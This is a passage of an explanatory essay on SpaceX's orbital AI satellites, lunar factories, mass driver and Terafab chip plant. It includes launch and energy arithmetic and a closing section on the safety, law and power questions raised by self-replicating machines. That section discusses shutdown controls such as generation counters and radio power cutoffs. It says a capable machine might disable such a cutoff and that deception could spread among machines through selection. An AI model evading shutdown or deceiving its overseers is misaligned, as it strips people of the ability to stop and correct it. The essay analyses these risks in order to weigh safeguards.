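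SpaceX should learn the real figure soon. In its June prospectus, it expected to start deploying such satellites as early as 2028, and in August Musk moved the first launches up to 2027. According to an investment article on Webull, SpaceX plans two prototypes in early 2027 and a production rate of about 1 GW a year by the end of that year. At 100 kW per tonne, 1 GW would fill 100 Starships. The article also says that each flight would carry 30 to 50 satellites and that SpaceX has asked regulators for permission to operate up to a million. If 30 to 50 satellites weigh 100 tonnes, a million would provide 200 to 330 GW, so launching a terawatt in one year would take several times as many satellites as SpaceX has requested.

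### Whether a terawatt would pay

The same ratio gives the launch cost per watt. SpaceX quotes a NASA figure of about $2,700 per kilogram for the first Falcon 9 rockets in 2010. At 10 grams per watt, that would be $27 a watt. SpaceX hopes Starship will cut the cost by at least 99% from the historical average of $18,500 per kilogram. That would bring it to $185 or less per kilogram, or at most $1.85 a watt.

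Musk guessed in August that a watt of Rubin hardware would bring in $30 to $50. He didn't say over what period, but he probably meant a year. If Starship meets its cost target, launching would be a small part of the business. The main question would then be whether computers in orbit last long enough, because technicians couldn't replace failed processors there as they do in data centres on the ground. Orbit also has advantages. SpaceX claims that panels in space generate more than five times as much energy per unit of area as panels on the ground, and the satellites don't need a connection to an overloaded power grid.

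But Musk's guess reflects a shortage. At $30 a watt, 1 TW would bring in $30 trillion, about as much as the American economy produces in a year. Customers could buy that much only if prices fell steeply or AI had made the economy far larger by then. Launching 10 million tonnes a year at $185 per kilogram would cost $1.85 trillion. SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $14.6 billion, or about $58 billion a year at that rate.

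SpaceX warns in its prospectus that these projects may not be commercially viable. Companies selling shares disclose nearly every risk they can think of, so the warning alone is weak evidence. SpaceX also describes its payload capacities as theoretical figures from computer simulations, so any total calculated by multiplying them by 50,000 is theoretical too.

SpaceX can at least afford to attempt the plan. It held $100 billion in cash and securities at the end of June, and the third-quarter results it presented on 20 October included its first profit, $4.4 billion. Wheatley reports that the presentation opened with a video of the latest Starship flight and a simulation of the next.

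### Factories that build satellites

In *‘Pure insanity’*, Gerut (2026) describes the lunar plan using SpaceX's filings and the August call. Machines would dig up regolith and extract minerals including aluminium, titanium and silicon. The factories would make most of each satellite from these minerals, with chips and some other materials coming from Earth. The mass driver would then launch the finished satellites.

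This division of work is sensible because the heaviest parts of an AI satellite are frames, solar panels and radiators, and the Moon has plenty of the metals and silicon they need. It also fits what Musk said in August, when he spoke of "solar and radiator production on the Moon" and did not mention chips.

In Musk's plan, robots would first help build factories, and the larger industry would then build the mass driver. Jaret Matthews, a former SpaceX engineer who runs the lunar rover company Astrolab, told Gerut that the site would need a road, power and communications before any factory. He said the factories would be fully robotic and would arrive in pieces for assembly on the surface. Optimus might be useful for that assembly and for repairs, since both involve many different tasks.

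The plan does not require robots that make robots. The lunar industry would produce useful objects (F in von Neumann's notation) without producing more constructors (A). It could grow only as fast as SpaceX delivered new robots and machinery, except for any simple structures the factories made for themselves.

Commercial pressure would push the industry part of the way towards closure. Steel frames, solar panels and furnace shells are heavy, so SpaceX would save a lot of money by making them on the Moon, both for its own factories and for satellites. It would save very little by making chips there, because chips are light. A profitable lunar industry might therefore stop at 99% closure by mass. Musk's August claim requires full closure, so somebody would have to pursue the last 1% for another reason, such as independence from Earth.

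### Ten launches for every landing

Cargo for the Moon takes many more launches than cargo for orbit, because a Starship arrives in orbit with almost no propellant left and tankers have to refill it. The trip from low orbit to the lunar surface takes a total change in speed of about 6 km/s. The mass of the ship when it leaves orbit is

m₀ = m₁ × e^(Δv/u)

where *m*₁ is the mass that lands, Δ*v* is the change in speed and *u* is the speed of the exhaust, about 3.7 km/s. If an empty ship weighs 120 tonnes and carries 100 tonnes of cargo, *m*₁ is 220 tonnes and *m*₀ is about 1,110. The ship needs roughly 890 tonnes of propellant, or nine tanker flights of 100 tonnes. With its own launch, that makes ten launches for each landing, and the ship stays on the Moon.

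A tonne on the Moon therefore costs ten times as many launches as a tonne in orbit. Building satellites there saves launches only if less than a tenth of their mass comes from Earth. For 1 TW of satellites, the number of 100-tonne launches would be:

| Where the satellites come from | Launches from Earth |
|---|---|
| Built on Earth | 100,000 |
| Built on the Moon, 10% imported | 100,000 |
| Built on the Moon, 5% imported | 50,000 |
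| Built on the Moon, 1% imported | 10,000 |
| Built on the Moon, only bare chips imported | about 400 |

The last row assumes 4 grams of silicon per kilowatt, including memory, which is roughly what the bare chips in an AI processor weigh. Shipping finished computers would defeat the purpose, because even the slimmed-down 4 kg computer would be 40% of the satellite's mass. So the lunar factories would have to make circuit boards, connectors and cooling plates around imported chips, which takes much more precise manufacturing than panels and radiators do. The table also leaves out the factories.

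By the same calculation, delivering the robots and solar panels for the system in Musk's August post would take 700 landings and 7,000 launches, which is 19 years of daily flights or about ten months of hourly ones. The million robots would weigh 60,000 tonnes, and lightweight space panels at 10 kg per kilowatt would add 10,000 tonnes for 1 GW. Ordinary glass-covered panels weigh about five times as much and would raise the total to 11,000 launches. These figures exclude the mines, furnaces and machine tools.

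The 700 empty ships would contain about 84,000 tonnes of useful metal, more than the robots weigh. Much of it would be stainless steel, which contains chromium and nickel, both hard to get from ordinary lunar soil.

Delivering a million robots would still be a poor use of rockets if a smaller seed could do the job. The fastest case in Metzger and colleagues' model started from 41 tonnes of equipment, which would fit in one ship. Anyone who could build a real replicator would send a few shiploads and let it grow. Needing to deliver a million robots would suggest that the system couldn't yet make its own.

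SpaceX has not yet made any of these landings. Shotwell told investors that transferring propellant in orbit was critical to SpaceX's plans and to the lunar lander it is building for NASA. SpaceX plans to dock Starship with NASA's Orion capsule in a 2027 test, then send an uncrewed cargo flight to the Moon, and then land people there in 2028.

### The mass driver

A mass driver makes more sense on the Moon than on Earth because the Moon has no air to slow or burn the payload, and its gravity is weak. An object escapes the Moon at about 2.4 km/s, compared with 11.2 km/s for Earth. The energy needed grows with the square of the speed, so leaving the Moon takes

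(11.2 / 2.4)² ≈ 22

times less energy per kilogram. Matthews gave Gerut a similar figure, about 20, and compared the machine to a high-speed train.

The track's length depends on how much acceleration the satellites can stand:

L = v² / 2a

At an acceleration of 100 times Earth's gravity, the track would be 2.9 km long, and a one-tonne satellite would press on its mount with the weight of 100 tonnes. At ten times, the track would be 29 km long. Solar panels and radiators are thin and delicate, so engineers would have to pack them very tightly or accept a longer track.

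To launch 1 TW a year in one-tonne satellites, the driver would have to fire one about every three seconds. Each shot takes 2.8 billion joules, so even a perfectly efficient driver would draw 0.9 GW on average. That would use up nearly all the solar power in Musk's August system, leaving almost none for a million robots. Launching 1,000 TW a year would take about a thousand such drivers and 900 GW to run them.

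In February, Musk said "We're actually going to have a mass driver on the Moon", according to The Space Review. In its prospectus, SpaceX says only that it intends to build one. A lunar mass driver is physically possible and would be made largely of metal, but SpaceX would need a large lunar industry before the driver had anything to launch.

### Terafab

The satellites will need chips whether they are built on Earth or on the Moon. SpaceX's prospectus describes Terafab as a chip-making project that aims in the long term to produce 1 TW of computing hardware a year. According to ABC News' *What to know about Elon Musk's massive $16.8 billion chip factory* (2026), the plant will stand about 70 miles from Houston and cover 100 million square feet (9.3 square kilometres). It will employ 3,000 people and house manufacturing, packaging and testing under one roof. Terafab's website forecasts that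 SpaceX and Tesla together will need more than 1 TW of computing, which would exceed the world's entire current supply.

Construction has only begun. *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab* (Jin, 2026) reports that by late September builders had poured concrete foundations and prepared steel reinforcement for the next sections, but were still clearing land.

The first phase will cost $16.8 billion, less than SpaceX's capital spending in the second quarter of 2026. That is roughly the price of one large modern chip plant, and a terawatt a year would need far more. If each silicon wafer yields 50 large AI chips and each chip supports 1 kW of computing, a terawatt a year would take 20 million wafers. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, could process about 17 million in all its plants in 2024. Memory chips would need many more wafers. Musk told investors that memory is the current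 bottleneck, with output growing by about 20% a year and demand by 200% or more.

SpaceX is expanding its AI compute without waiting for Terafab. It had 1.4 GW at the end of June and expected more than 2 GW by the end of the year. Musk said in August that the company had decided to build exclusively on NVIDIA's hardware, and the first Starmind satellites will use it too. This makes the early satellites more credible, because they don't depend on an unfinished plant.

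Terafab's output also limits the lunar plan. At its long-term target, Terafab would supply chips for 1 TW of satellites a year, which Musk believes SpaceX could launch from Earth. If so, lunar factories would reduce launches but add no computing capacity. To reach 500 to 1,000 TW a year, SpaceX would need either the output of 500 to 1,000 Terafabs or chip plants on the Moon. The memo's largest numbers therefore depend on chipmaking, the part of self-replication that engineers understand least.

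### Working on the lunar surface

Jim Cantrell, SpaceX's first vice president of business development and now head of the rocket company Phantom Space, thinks robots on the Moon would need little beyond electricity and "a little bit of lubrication in the joints". Matthews, who has built hardware for the Moon, told Gerut that "everything is trying to kill you" there. Matthews's account is more convincing for a machine like Optimus, which Tesla designed to work indoors, in air.

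Lunar dust is jagged because no wind or water has worn it smooth. It carries an electric charge, jumps onto solar panels and cuts their output. It would also get into a robot's joints and grind the gears, and Tesla is already struggling to make Optimus's gears and hands last on Earth. Ordinary greases evaporate in a vacuum, so the robot would need seals and special lubricants.

Temperature is another problem. According to Matthews, a machine's shaded side can be at about −184 °C while its sunlit side is above the boiling point of water. Parts that expand by different amounts can jam or crack. The robot would also have trouble shedding its own heat. A person-sized body with a surface at 50 °C radiates about 1 kW into a dark sky, roughly the power a working humanoid draws. But near the equator, the ground reaches about 120 °C at noon and would radiate roughly as much heat back onto the robot,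 and direct sunlight would add more. Reflective covers and separate radiators could solve this if the robot kept them free of dust. The robot could also work near the poles, where the ground stays cooler.

The Moon's weak gravity makes lifting easier but digging harder. A 60 kg robot weighs as much there as a 10 kg object does on Earth, so its feet slip when it pushes with about a sixth of the force it could use on Earth. Heavy wheeled machines, or machines that anchor themselves, would be better for most of the mining.

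Engineers know how to work on these problems, and rovers have survived on the Moon for months. The people Gerut interviewed mostly doubted the schedule rather than the physics. Cantrell called the plan "pure insanity" but said Musk would do it anyway. Cantrell also judged lunar factories "very feasible", though he wondered whether he would live to see them succeed. Ryan Westerdahl, a former SpaceX engineer who heads the satellite company Turion Space, said that Musk is "usually off by a few years". Westerdahl expects a commercial market for lunar satellites and for helium-3, a possible fusion fuel, and noted that NASA has committed another $20 billion over seven years to a Moon base.

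All three engineers used to work for SpaceX and now run space companies, so they know the subject well but would also gain from a lunar boom. Matthews's remark that minerals on the Moon occur in about the same proportions as on Earth is fair for aluminium and silicon, but much too optimistic for carbon and copper. The engineers were judging a plan to build satellites with imported chips, so their support is weak evidence on whether the factories could ever build themselves.

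## Safety, law and power if robots multiply

SpaceX's planned lunar factories would stop expanding soon after the company stopped sending them robots. A factory that built its own robots could keep expanding even if its owner lost control of it or went bankrupt. No such factory exists, so the danger isn't immediate. But whoever designs one will have to decide how people could stop it, and the simplest ways to do that conflict with Musk's claim that the system would need only local materials.

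### Why copies are harder to control

A carmaker can recall a faulty model because cars don't multiply during the recall. Replicators do. If people disabled 99% of a faulty population, the remaining 1% would need only

log₂(100) ≈ 6.6

doublings to restore it, which is less than seven years at one doubling a year. To eliminate the fault, people would have to keep disabling machines faster than the machines built new ones.

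Supervision has to grow too. If a million robots needed 10,400 human helpers, ten doublings of the robot population would raise that number to about 10.6 million. AI systems could do most of this work, but they might share the robots' faults, especially if both ran the same model.

A replicator also passes on its instructions, and Von Neumann's copier would duplicate any mistakes along with the rest. A wrong furnace setting in an ordinary robot spoils a batch of metal, but if that setting is in the description that new factories inherit, every descendant spoils its metal too.

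The NASA team that designed a self-copying lunar factory in 1980 expected large factories to be fairly easy to control, according to *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), the National Space Society's copy of the team's chapter. The team worried more about replicators weighing between 100 kg and 10 tonnes, because a large population of them would resemble a wild ecology and might be almost physically impossible to control. By this reasoning, the system in Musk's August post would be safer than a single robot that could copy itself, because a million robots would depend on a few big furnaces, power stations and chip plants that people could find and disconnect.

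The best-known fear about replicators is "grey goo", a runaway population of tiny machines that consumes everything around it. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, considers this fear greatly exaggerated but thinks designers must still deal with it. He cites Freitas's estimate that runaway replication on Earth would warm the planet by at least 4 °C within two years, so people would easily detect it. People might detect the replication and still be unable to stop it.

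### Copying errors and selection

Living things evolve because their genes change slightly from one generation to the next. Machines need not change in this way. If a description contains *L* bits and each bit has a chance *u* of changing during copying, the chance of a perfect copy is

(1 − u)^L ≈ e^(−uL)

If the software and designs for a whole robot industry took up 10¹³ bits, a little over a terabyte, and copying changed one bit in 10¹⁵, about 1% of copies would contain an error. But a machine can calculate a checksum, a short number that depends on every bit of the file, compare it with the original's, and copy the file again if the two differ. A good 256-bit checksum would miss a random error about once in 10⁷⁷ cases.

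Some researchers have argued that self-copying machines would accumulate errors over generations and eventually fail. The error correction Ellery proposes would almost certainly prevent errors from building up in stored files.

Physical errors are harder to prevent. If each generation copied its measuring gauges from the previous generation's, with a random error of 0.001 millimetres each time, the gauges would typically be off by 0.01 millimetres after 100 generations, which is too much for precision gears. The machines could avoid this drift by checking their gauges against something that doesn't change, such as the wavelength of a particular laser.

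Error correction also preserves any design mistakes or malicious instructions in the original description. It doesn't prevent changes that the designers want, either. The NASA team expected factories to adapt their offspring to new surroundings, and robots that learn from experience might pass on what they learned.

Once machines inherit differences, selection can act on them. In the NASA team's simplest example, a machine neglects its other work to concentrate on reproducing, and its descendants could dominate the population. The descendants of a machine that repaired its relatives and dismantled other machines could also dominate. Other machines might then benefit from imitating the signal that identified relatives, and deception would spread without anyone programming it.

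This would probably take a long time. Suppose ordinary factories double every two years because they spend half their output on useful goods, while a faulty one spends everything on copies and doubles every year. If one factory in a million is faulty, the faulty kind takes 40 years to catch up:

2^(t − t/2) = 1,000,000, so t ≈ 40

By then the ordinary factories would also have multiplied a millionfold, so a shortage of ore or energy might well have stopped both kinds.

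A bad software update could reach every robot in a day. Exact copying adds to this danger because identical machines share the same weaknesses. If the machines have good error correction, an ordinary engineering mistake or deliberate misuse is therefore more likely to cause a disaster than evolution is.

### Why nobody's probes are here

In 1980 Frank Tipler inferred from the absence of alien probes that humanity is alone. His argument depends on the low cost of replicating probes, whose makers would have to pay only for the first one because its descendants would build the rest. According to *Prospect of von Neumann probes and the implications for the Sagan–Tipler debate* (2022), even slow probes could explore a significant fraction of the galaxy within 18 million years, less than 0.2% of the galaxy's age.

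Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that a prudent civilisation would never build such machines. As Ellery summarises their argument, unchecked probes would consume the galaxy within about 150 generations, reach a population of about 10⁴⁷ and then cannibalise each other.

That number is impossible for anything like a spacecraft. The galaxy's stars and gas weigh roughly 2 × 10⁴¹ kg, so each of 10⁴⁷ probes could weigh only about 2 milligrams. Probes also can't travel faster than light, so in the long run the volume they occupy can grow only with the cube of time, which is much slower than repeated doubling. But Sagan and Newman's argument doesn't depend on that number, because a civilization could reasonably refuse to release machines it could never recall, even if they would consume only one planetary system.

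The weakness of their reply is that it requires every civilization, and every group within it able to build a probe, to refuse. Ellery doubts that anyone would give up such a useful technology. He also points out that replication can end, since species do go extinct, and that designers could limit the number of generations. He does not think evolution would remove the probes either. If some preyed on others, standard population models predict that the numbers of both would rise and fall in cycles. This is less certain, because real populations can die out at the bottom of such a cycle.

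In Ellery's version of Tipler's inference, described in Centauri Dreams' *Probing the Galaxy* (2022), humans are already developing self-replication, so other civilizations would have done so too, and a lack of probes would mean there are no other civilizations. The argument relies on his belief that the technology is close. If packing a whole industry into a spacecraft is extremely difficult, the galaxy could contain many civilizations and no probes. People have also barely searched the Moon and the asteroids, where Ellery suggests looking for traces.

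The absence of probes is therefore poor evidence about whether replicators are dangerous. But the problem with Sagan and Newman's reply would also arise on Earth, where one company's decision not to build the machine would achieve little if another built it anyway.

### How people might stop them

The NASA team proposed giving each factory a limited number of generations. The factory would mark one off whenever it copied itself, and the last generation would be unable to copy itself. Ten generations of doubling would turn one factory into 1,024.

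Ellery compares this to telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes. They shorten each time a cell divides, which stops most human cells after about 50 divisions. Cancer cells escape the limit by rebuilding their telomeres, and Ellery concludes that machines could similarly escape the limits set by their counters. If each counter had a one-in-a-million chance of failing, a million machines would have a 63% chance of at least one failure. Several independent counters in each machine would make accidental failure far less likely, but they would not help if they all shared a design flaw.

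The NASA team also suggested a radio signal that would cut a factory's main power supply. This should work better on machines than on living things, because a factory depends on a central supply, while every cell makes its own usable energy. But a sufficiently capable machine might disable the cutoff. The team thought this would require at least four abilities: forming new concepts, inspecting itself, writing its own programs and rebuilding its own hardware.

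AI models can already write and inspect programs, and robots able to maintain each other without people could rebuild their own hardware. The Von Neumann machine Musk describes would therefore probably have all four abilities. Whether it would use them to avoid a shutdown would depend on its training and goals.

If other methods failed, people could release predator machines to dismantle the replicators, though somebody would also have to control the predators. The NASA team thought that even a slowly growing number of predators could control an exponentially growing population, because taking a machine apart is much quicker than building one. But the predators would have to start early. One that dismantled 1,000 machines a year could hold back about 1,400 replicators that doubled yearly, so a billion replicators would require around 700,000 predators.

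Freitas and Merkle discuss designing replicators to depend on people. A replicator might need people to supply a part it can't make, or it might receive its building instructions by radio instead of storing them. In von Neumann's terms, a replicator that relies on broadcasts has the machinery, A + B + C, but not the tape, φ. If the transmitter stops, no machine can build another unless it has recorded the broadcast, so designers would have to limit the machines' memory or encrypt the instructions.

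These safeguards work by leaving closure incomplete. A machine that needs imported parts lacks closure in matter, and one that needs a broadcast lacks closure in information. Musk's phrase "entirely from local materials" rules out imported parts, and "by itself" arguably rules out the broadcast. Full closure therefore removes the simplest way to limit replication. Ellery wants to control lunar machines by withholding salt and some scarce metals. He accepts that this wouldn't work for an interstellar probe, so only error correction remains from his earlier proposals.

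An early lunar industry would have this brake without anyone designing it, because it would need chips from Earth. If shipments stopped, existing robots would still run and growth might continue until the stock of chips ran out, but then it would end. The safest policy would be to keep chipmaking on Earth even after machines could do it elsewhere. There is also commercial pressure to do so. The main reason to remove the brake would be independence from Earth, which is also why Musk wants a city on Mars.

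### Control of the "robot army"

Safety also depends on who controls the robots, a question Musk raised on Tesla's earnings call of 22 October 2025. If he built "this enormous robot army", he asked, "can I just be ousted at some point in the future?", according to the transcript in Electrek's *Elon Musk says he needs $1 trillion to control Tesla’s robot army* (2025). He said he wanted "a strong influence" over the robots, but not control. Bloomberg's *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan* (2025) quotes him as wanting power, but "not so much that I can't be fired if I go insane".

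Musk probably meant a very large workforce when he said "army". An Electrek article openly hostile to him answered that people must be able to remove anyone who controls an army. This point is fair even if he meant a workforce, because a robot that can handle any tool could also handle a weapon.

Musk's power differs greatly between the company that makes the robots and the one that would carry them into space:

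| Company | Musk's share of the votes |
|---|---|
| Tesla, December 2026 | Nearly 20% |
| Tesla, if he met every target in his pay plan | About 29% |
| SpaceX | 82–85% |
| The two combined, at November 2026 valuations | About 56% |

Other shareholders can outvote Musk at Tesla but not at SpaceX, because his SpaceX Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board. SpaceX states in its prospectus that he will be able to decide matters that require shareholder approval. Fortune (2026) put his voting power after the June share sale at about 82.4%. The higher figure comes from *SpaceX-Tesla merger could provide 56% voting control for Elon Musk* (Mullick, 2026), which reports on a Reuters analysis. Musk received the votes attached to his SpaceX pay award immediately, but he gets the shares' financial value only if he meets targets that include a Mars colony of a million people.

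A merger would give Musk majority control of Optimus too. Barclays analysts estimate, according to Mullick, that he would own about 37% of the combined company and hold 56% of its votes. Shareholders could then no longer dismiss him against his will, so the merger would remove the limit that he said in October 2025 he wanted.

In October 2026 Musk called a merger of Tesla and SpaceX "a good idea" and said both companies had formed special committees to consider it. He cited their overlapping work on robotics and chip design, according to *Elon Musk says Tesla-SpaceX merger would be 'a good idea'* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Musk says he has withdrawn from the negotiations, but SpaceX says any deal would need his approval. Holders of half of all Tesla's shares would also have to vote for it, according to *Tesla, SpaceX yet to agree on mega merger* (2026), a Reuters report published the day after Tesla's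 December meeting. Tesla's chair said at that meeting that the talks were progressing but might not end in agreement.

The merger would also put robots, rockets and chips under one owner. The companies aim to start volume production at Terafab, their joint chip project, in 2028, according to National Business Daily's *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘曦, 2026). The person with the most to gain from growth would then control any limit on it that depends on withholding chips.

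### Whether a lead would last

A replicating workforce could give its owner more lasting power than an ordinary fortune. Rich people and governments depend on workers, soldiers and officials, who can strike, leave or refuse orders. Robots that did all this work would remove that limit. They could also finance their own expansion. The NASA team imagined a factory that grew a thousandfold over 20 years. If each unit of capacity then made goods worth a tenth of its original cost every year, and inflation averaged 10%, the factory would repay the investment in about a month.

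How far ahead the first owner would get depends on the doubling time. If two owners' industries both double every *T* years and one starts *D* years earlier, the leader stays ahead by a factor of

2^(D/T)

A leader with a two-year head start would have four times as much industry as a follower if industry doubled every year, and 256 times as much if it doubled every three months. If doubling took 12 years, the leader would have only 12% more. A lasting lead is therefore a serious concern in a fast industrial explosion but much less so for a slow lunar industry.

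Competitors could also grow faster. If a leader doubled in size every year, a rival a quarter of its size that doubled every 0.8 years would catch up in eight years. But this calculation ignores that a leader with enough industry could buy up scarce inputs or occupy the best sites first. Tesla already has strong rivals in humanoid robots, especially in China. The NASA team doubted that any government or company could keep replicating technology to itself for long. It considered selling "mule" factories, which could manufacture goods but not copy themselves, and predicted a black market in "bootstrap kits" that would let them do so.

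For now, slow growth is the more reassuring reply. Musk doesn't expect to make a useful Optimus at scale until around the end of 2027, and no robot can yet make its own parts. Governments and competitors should therefore have years of warning before any replicator becomes important. They would have less if AI quickly solved the remaining engineering problems.

Governments could also take control. On Earth, factories need land, permits and electricity, and governments can tax them, break up their owners or seize them. These powers are a strong check as long as governments act independently of the owner. But Musk spent more than $276 million on Republican campaigns before the November 2026 midterm elections, according to The American Bazaar. A government that took over a replicating workforce would also have excessive power itself, so courts and legislatures would need to be able to restrain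 it.

Ownership could still matter even if the machines made everyone rich, contrary to the most optimistic reply. Abundance would make it easier for owners to share but would not oblige them to, and people with all the goods they wanted could still have no say over the machines that supplied them. The NASA team thought replicating factories could supply almost any product in nearly unlimited quantities, and that moving heavy industry to the Moon might let much of Earth return to wilderness. But it also expected countries without the technology to fear a growing gap between "the haves and the have-nots".

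### Autonomous industry under space law

The main law for other worlds is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 countries have joined, including the United States, China and Russia. It was not written with self-copying factories in mind, but several of its rules would apply to them.

Under Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, no country can claim the Moon or a planet as its territory, whether by declaration, use or occupation. Article IV bans military bases and weapons tests there, so a literal robot army would be illegal on Mars. Article VI makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space and requires "authorization and continuing supervision", so the American government would have to supervise a Tesla or SpaceX factory on Mars. In 2020, SpaceX's customer terms for Starlink described Mars as a "free planet" outside the authority of any government on Earth,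 but a private contract can't override the treaty.

The treaty doesn't specify how closely a government must supervise, which matters for a system meant to work "by itself". A government might only need to license the company and read its reports, or its officials might need to be able to stop the machines.

Liability is also unclear. Article VII makes a country liable for damage by objects that it launches or that are launched from its territory, but a robot built on Mars from Martian rock was never launched. Lawyers could argue that the country that launched the seed factory is liable for all its descendants, but no court has tested this. Ownership is somewhat clearer, because Article VIII protects the ownership of launched objects, "including objects landed or constructed on a celestial body". The NASA team raised a harder case on Earth, in which a machine leased from one country makes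 offspring from another country's soil. The team suggested that the borrower might keep the offspring and pay royalties.

Article IX requires countries to show regard for each other's activities and to consult before causing harmful interference. Self-replicating industry could easily cause such interference. The NASA team warned that small gas leaks from millions of machines could give the Moon enough atmosphere to disrupt mass drivers and factories that need a vacuum.

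The Artemis Accords add political commitments that are not legally binding. The United States and seven other countries first signed them in 2020, and more than 50 countries have now joined. The signatories agree that mining alone doesn't amount to claiming territory. They also accept temporary "safety zones", in which operators announce their work so that others can avoid interfering. The zones can change with the work, and the Accords set no maximum size. An industry that started on one square kilometre and doubled its area every year would cover the Moon's 38 million square kilometres in about 25 years. Long before that, it could occupy the few polar peaks with almost constant sunlight without formally claiming them. The Accords also mainly concern government space agencies and those acting for them, so they might not cover a company's private project.

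The Moon Agreement of 1979 calls the Moon "the common heritage of mankind" and provides for an international system to manage its resources. The NASA team expected other countries to invoke this idea against an American replicating factory. But fewer than 20 countries belong to the agreement, and none of the three largest space powers does.

Planetary protection rules concern another kind of replicator, microbes from Earth. The international Committee on Space Research (COSPAR) publishes guidelines that space agencies generally follow. For landings on Mars, the traditional limit is about 300,000 bacterial spores on a spacecraft's exposed surfaces, with stricter limits where Earth life might grow. If 700 Starships delivered Musk's million robots, they could bring 210 million spores even if every ship met the basic limit. Robots built on Mars would bring no new microbes from Earth, but their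 factories would melt ice and create warm, wet places where microbes already brought from Earth might survive. The guidelines cover such places but don't limit the number of machines.

None of these agreements requires an off switch, limits the number of generations or asks a government to approve self-replication. Governments' most practical power is over launches. The United States licenses every commercial rocket that leaves its territory, and before allowing one to carry a seed factory, it could require the factory to have an off switch or depend on imported chips. It could also refuse later shipments if the owner broke the conditions, though that threat would no longer work once the factory needed nothing more from Earth.
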